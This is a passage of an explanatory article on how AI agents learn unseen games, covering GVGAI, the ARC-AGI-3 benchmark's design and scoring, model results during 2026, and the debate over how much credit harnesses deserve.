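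Someone also has to write the rules in the logical language. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model turn rules in English and some recorded games into a Python program that lists the legal moves, calculates what each one does and recognises the end of the game. Monte Carlo tree search then used that program to choose moves. The researchers tested this method on ten games, four of which they had invented for the test. It matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of them.

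### When the agent gets a simulator

In the General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), which began in 2014, agents are not given the rules of the games. In the planning track, the agent receives a simulator and a list of the objects on the screen. It can copy the current state of the game and try actions in the copy to see what happens, but it has only 40 milliseconds to choose each action.

Tree search won here too. The first winner searched over sequences of actions and simulated each one afresh, because many of the games involve chance. A later program, YOLOBOT, won several editions by switching search methods based on whether a game seemed to involve chance. Even the best planners won only about half of the games. With five possible actions, there are almost 10 million ten-action sequences, so an agent is unlikely to find a distant reward in 40 milliseconds unless something nearby points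 toward it.

A learning track followed in 2017, in which agents could not use the simulator. They had a few minutes to practise on some levels of a new game and then played other levels of it. This directly tested how well agents could learn an unseen game, and the first entries did little better than random play.

| Test | Rules | Simulator | Sign of success | Time to think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
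| General Game Playing | Given in full | The agent can build one from the rules | Winning conditions given | Usually seconds per move |
| GVGAI, planning | Hidden | Given | Score and result | 40 milliseconds per action |
| GVGAI, learning | Hidden | None | Score and result | 40 milliseconds per action |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Hidden | None | The next level appears | No limit per action |

### Games with no stated goal

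ARC-AGI-3 gives the agent the least information of the four. It is a set of 135 new games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, and the test follows his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns except short animations that follow an action. The official instructions begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They don't explain what winning involves or what the keys do.

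Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to act as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". A player can rely only on basic expectations about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals, much the same list that Chollet drew from developmental psychology. Having read many game guides should therefore help an agent very little.

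The foundation also tried to keep the games different from one another. It compared a single program that solves two games with two programs that each solve one. If the single program was less than half as long as the other two combined, the games were probably too similar. To rule out lucky wins, the foundation ran a million random actions in each game and required that they never complete a level after the tutorial.

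Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", for testing commercial models over the internet, and the remaining 55 are for an annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

### How the score is calculated

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people took when they first saw the game. Ten members of the public tried each game. For every level, the foundation ranked those who completed it by number of actions and took the middle person as the baseline, or the slower of the middle two if the number was even. The score for a level is

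level score = [min(1.15, h / a)]²

where h is the baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions.

| Agent's actions | Ratio h / a | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, reduced to 1.15 | 132% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4% |

Squaring the ratio is what makes the test so strict. An agent that solves every level but always takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%. The limit of 1.15 stops an agent from making up for many failures with one lucky shortcut. (The paper's text gives the highest level score as 115%, but its formula squares 1.15 and so allows 132%.)

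Later levels count for more:

game score = sum of (level number × level score) / sum of all level numbers

In a game with five levels, the level weights, 1 to 5, add up to 15. If an agent scores 100%, 64% and 25% on the first three levels and fails the fourth, its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or about 20%. The game score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15 or 40%, however efficiently the agent played them. The final score is the average over all games.

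To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since the agent could have earned no more than 4% for that level. But a stopped agent also never reaches the later levels, which it might have played efficiently.

### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, every leading model scored below 1% on its semi-private games. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4% and GPT-5.4 with 0.2%. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 soon raised the record to 30.2%.

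In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. With a harness that also preserved the model's reasoning between turns, Astra scored 99.9%. It took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the later scores, taken from results ARC Prize released on 4 December. The table combines them with the earlier scores.

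| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (by December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (by December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (by December) | 81.2% | |

A score such as 62.7% is hard to interpret by itself, because an agent could get about that much either by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline or by playing most games perfectly and failing completely in the rest.

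The annual competition is a different test because entries must run without internet access on limited hardware, which rules out the largest models. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. No one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3, even though commercial models have reached 100% on the semi-private games.

### How an agent works out the rules

Many of the successful agents write down their guesses about a game and test them, often in the form of a program. Suppose the grid shows a blue square, some grey cells and a yellow outline. An agent might proceed like this:

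1. It presses a key, and the blue square moves one cell to the right. It writes a short program in which this key always moves the square right.
2. It presses the key several more times. The square stops next to a grey cell, which the program did not predict.
3. It adds a rule that grey cells block movement, then runs the new program on every action so far to check that it reproduces every recorded picture.
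4. It guesses that the level ends when the square is inside the yellow outline. It uses the program to search for the shortest route there.
5. It follows the route and compares each new picture with the program's prediction. If they differ, it stops and revises the program.

Steps 3 and 4 don't count against the agent's score, because the scoring rules count only actions in the real game. An agent with an accurate program can therefore try thousands of routes in it and then play the best one. The simulator in GVGAI gave agents the same advantage, but here the agent has to write the simulator itself.

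EMPA, the theory-based agent that rivalled people at simple games, also learned rules and planned with them, but it could only learn rules written in one game-description language. A language model can write any rule that a programming language can express, which loosens EMPA's most restrictive assumption but also allows bad programs. For example, a program could reproduce every recorded picture by listing what happened after each action, like the lookup table for chess, but it couldn't predict new pictures. Some agents therefore apply Occam's razor by regularly rewriting their programs to make them simpler.

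Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter, and then writes a program for how they change. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored about 99% on the public games, partly because the researchers replayed some of them. They ran Opus 4.8 first, used the stronger Fable 5 to replay any game in which Opus scored below 80, and kept the better score.

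Other agents rely more on notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents a competition entry that tests its guesses with short series of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts that remain available after the model's context fills up. Without a record of rejected guesses, an agent may waste actions testing them again. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics card. Its weights were not updated on the test games, so it kept whatever it learned about a game in its context and files.

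*Continual Harness* applied a similar approach to ARC-AGI-3, using a system that had earlier played Pokémon. The system stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own instructions as it plays. Fox and colleagues, who won first place for best paper in the 2026 competition, instead gave the model a complete record of its observations and actions and let it search that record with code.

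ARC Prize found that, without a special harness, GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning.

It is less clear which of these techniques matter most. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, points out that an earlier agent combined a program of the rules, regular simplification and exact checks against past play, so no one could tell from its score which had helped. The same is true of most of these systems. Frieder concludes that high scores come from many complementary choices rather than any single component.

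### How much credit belongs to the harness

The foundation originally firmly opposed harnesses. Its official leaderboard gave every model the same short instructions and no tools, because the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the ingenuity of the people who prepared it for the test. It argued that a truly general system would not need help designed for a particular kind of task.

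The foundation also had some evidence. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried these harnesses on the whole public set. In a version of TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In BP35, it scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. However, it does not list TR87 among the three games the researchers targeted, so the example seems to show that a harness can help a great deal in some new games and not at all in others.

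OpenAI objected to the supposedly neutral setup. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

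OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarises a long record instead of cutting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products.

Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder reports that he considers settings acceptable if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them. Comparisons are less equal when companies use different settings, but Chollet thinks this is tolerable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize published both kinds of score for GPT-6 Astra five weeks after OpenAI's complaint.

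The Decoder also describes Sol's 38.3% as beating Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but this probably isn't a fair comparison. Sol's score is for the public games, which are easier. Opus 5's is probably for the semi-private games, because the previous record of 7.8%, which it beat by a factor of four, was set on those.

Astra's results show the difference memory makes. The table gives its scores and the total cost of each test at four levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

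| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, more thinking raised the score by 24 points, but it made almost no difference when the model could keep its reasoning. This suggests that under the standard harness the model spent much of its thinking recovering what it had already worked out. More thinking also reduced the cost, because the model solved levels in fewer actions and so made fewer requests.

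Preserving a model's reasoning seems fair in a test of learning. People who take the test don't forget their thoughts after every move, and an agent that does lacks something in-context learning depends on. The standard score is still useful for the narrower purpose of measuring how well a model can play from its own notes. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness, but the order might change if both models' reasoning were preserved.

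A harness with instructions for approaching this kind of game is harder to defend. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings and 95.35% with Schema, although Schema's figure again includes second attempts. For that model, most of the improvement therefore came from Schema's method of writing and testing programs. Schema's designers could study the public games, so it is uncertain how much of the gain would carry over to the private ones.

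In September, Astra scored 99.9%, higher than either of Schema's scores, even though its games were harder and private and its harness gave it no method for working out the rules. The models themselves must therefore have improved a lot. Scores with the standard harness also suggest this, rising from 0.5% to 81.2% between March and December while models still had only notes to rely on. The foundation had predicted in its paper that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning.

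Too much help may even make smaller models perform worse. ARC Prize describes The Duck, a Tufa Labs entry that won a preliminary prize in June with a model of 27 billion weights. Its harness lets the model write and run its own Python code and drops the oldest messages when the context fills up. Tufa Labs found that hand-designed tools made the results worse, and credits the gains to better models and to using images as well as text.

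### What a score of 100% means

An agent with a perfect score plays much better than an ordinary person. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The foundation says that people can solve all of the games, but it accepted a game if just two of its ten testers completed every level. The baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who failed to finish it.

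In other respects the comparison favours the agent. The score is based on actions and does not include computation, time or money, so the agent can think for as long as it likes between turns and search thousands of routes in its own simulator without lowering its score. If Astra played each of the 55 semi-private games once, its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. People finish most of the games in a few minutes.

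The models had not seen the private games, but they may have trained on similar ones. Anyone could study the 25 public games from March onward, and a company could have a language model write thousands of games like them for training. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. While solving one, Gemini 3 used the official numbering of the colours, although nobody had mentioned the test or its colour codes. No similar evidence has emerged about models tested on ARC-AGI-3, and the private games are meant to differ from the public ones. Still, nobody outside the companies can check what the models trained on, so it is hard to say how much of the progress would extend to very different games.

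Even so, this is the clearest evidence so far that an agent can learn a game it has never seen. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal, the later levels depend on what it discovered in the earlier ones, and it succeeds within a single session with its weights unchanged. The first agents in GVGAI's learning track could do almost none of this.

### Games that people choose to play

Most ordinary video games keep running while the player decides what to do, so they place different demands on an agent. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median on AI GameStore, where many of the games require quick reactions.

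The models in that test date from 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do. The tested models were weak in memory, planning and learning how a game works. ARC-AGI-3 also tests these skills, and models have improved enormously on it. But ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based, so this progress is weaker evidence about games that require a jump at exactly the right moment.

Early in 2026, Togelius, Georgios Yannakakis and Sam Earle proposed an even broader test, in which a general game player should be able to learn any of the top 100 games on Steam or in Apple's App Store in about the time a person would need. They argued that existing systems fell far short of this and would almost certainly fail at a game they had never seen.

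That was a fair description of the evidence when the best models scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, but it is no longer true of turn-based puzzle games, and it may not hold for some commercial games either. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training cutoff, so no guide to it could have been in the training data. This is a single success in a sequel, though, and the model probably knew a lot about the first game.

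No agent has met the challenge yet. One agent would have to learn all of the most popular games, including shooters, racing games, strategy games and online games against other people. Lumine 2 comes closest in the range of games it can play, but its published results don't show how its learning in new games compares with a person's. Its main weakness is remembering and learning during play, which this challenge would test most. GPT-6 Astra does both well in ARC-AGI-3, but there it can pause to think before every move, which it couldn't do in most of the top 100 games.
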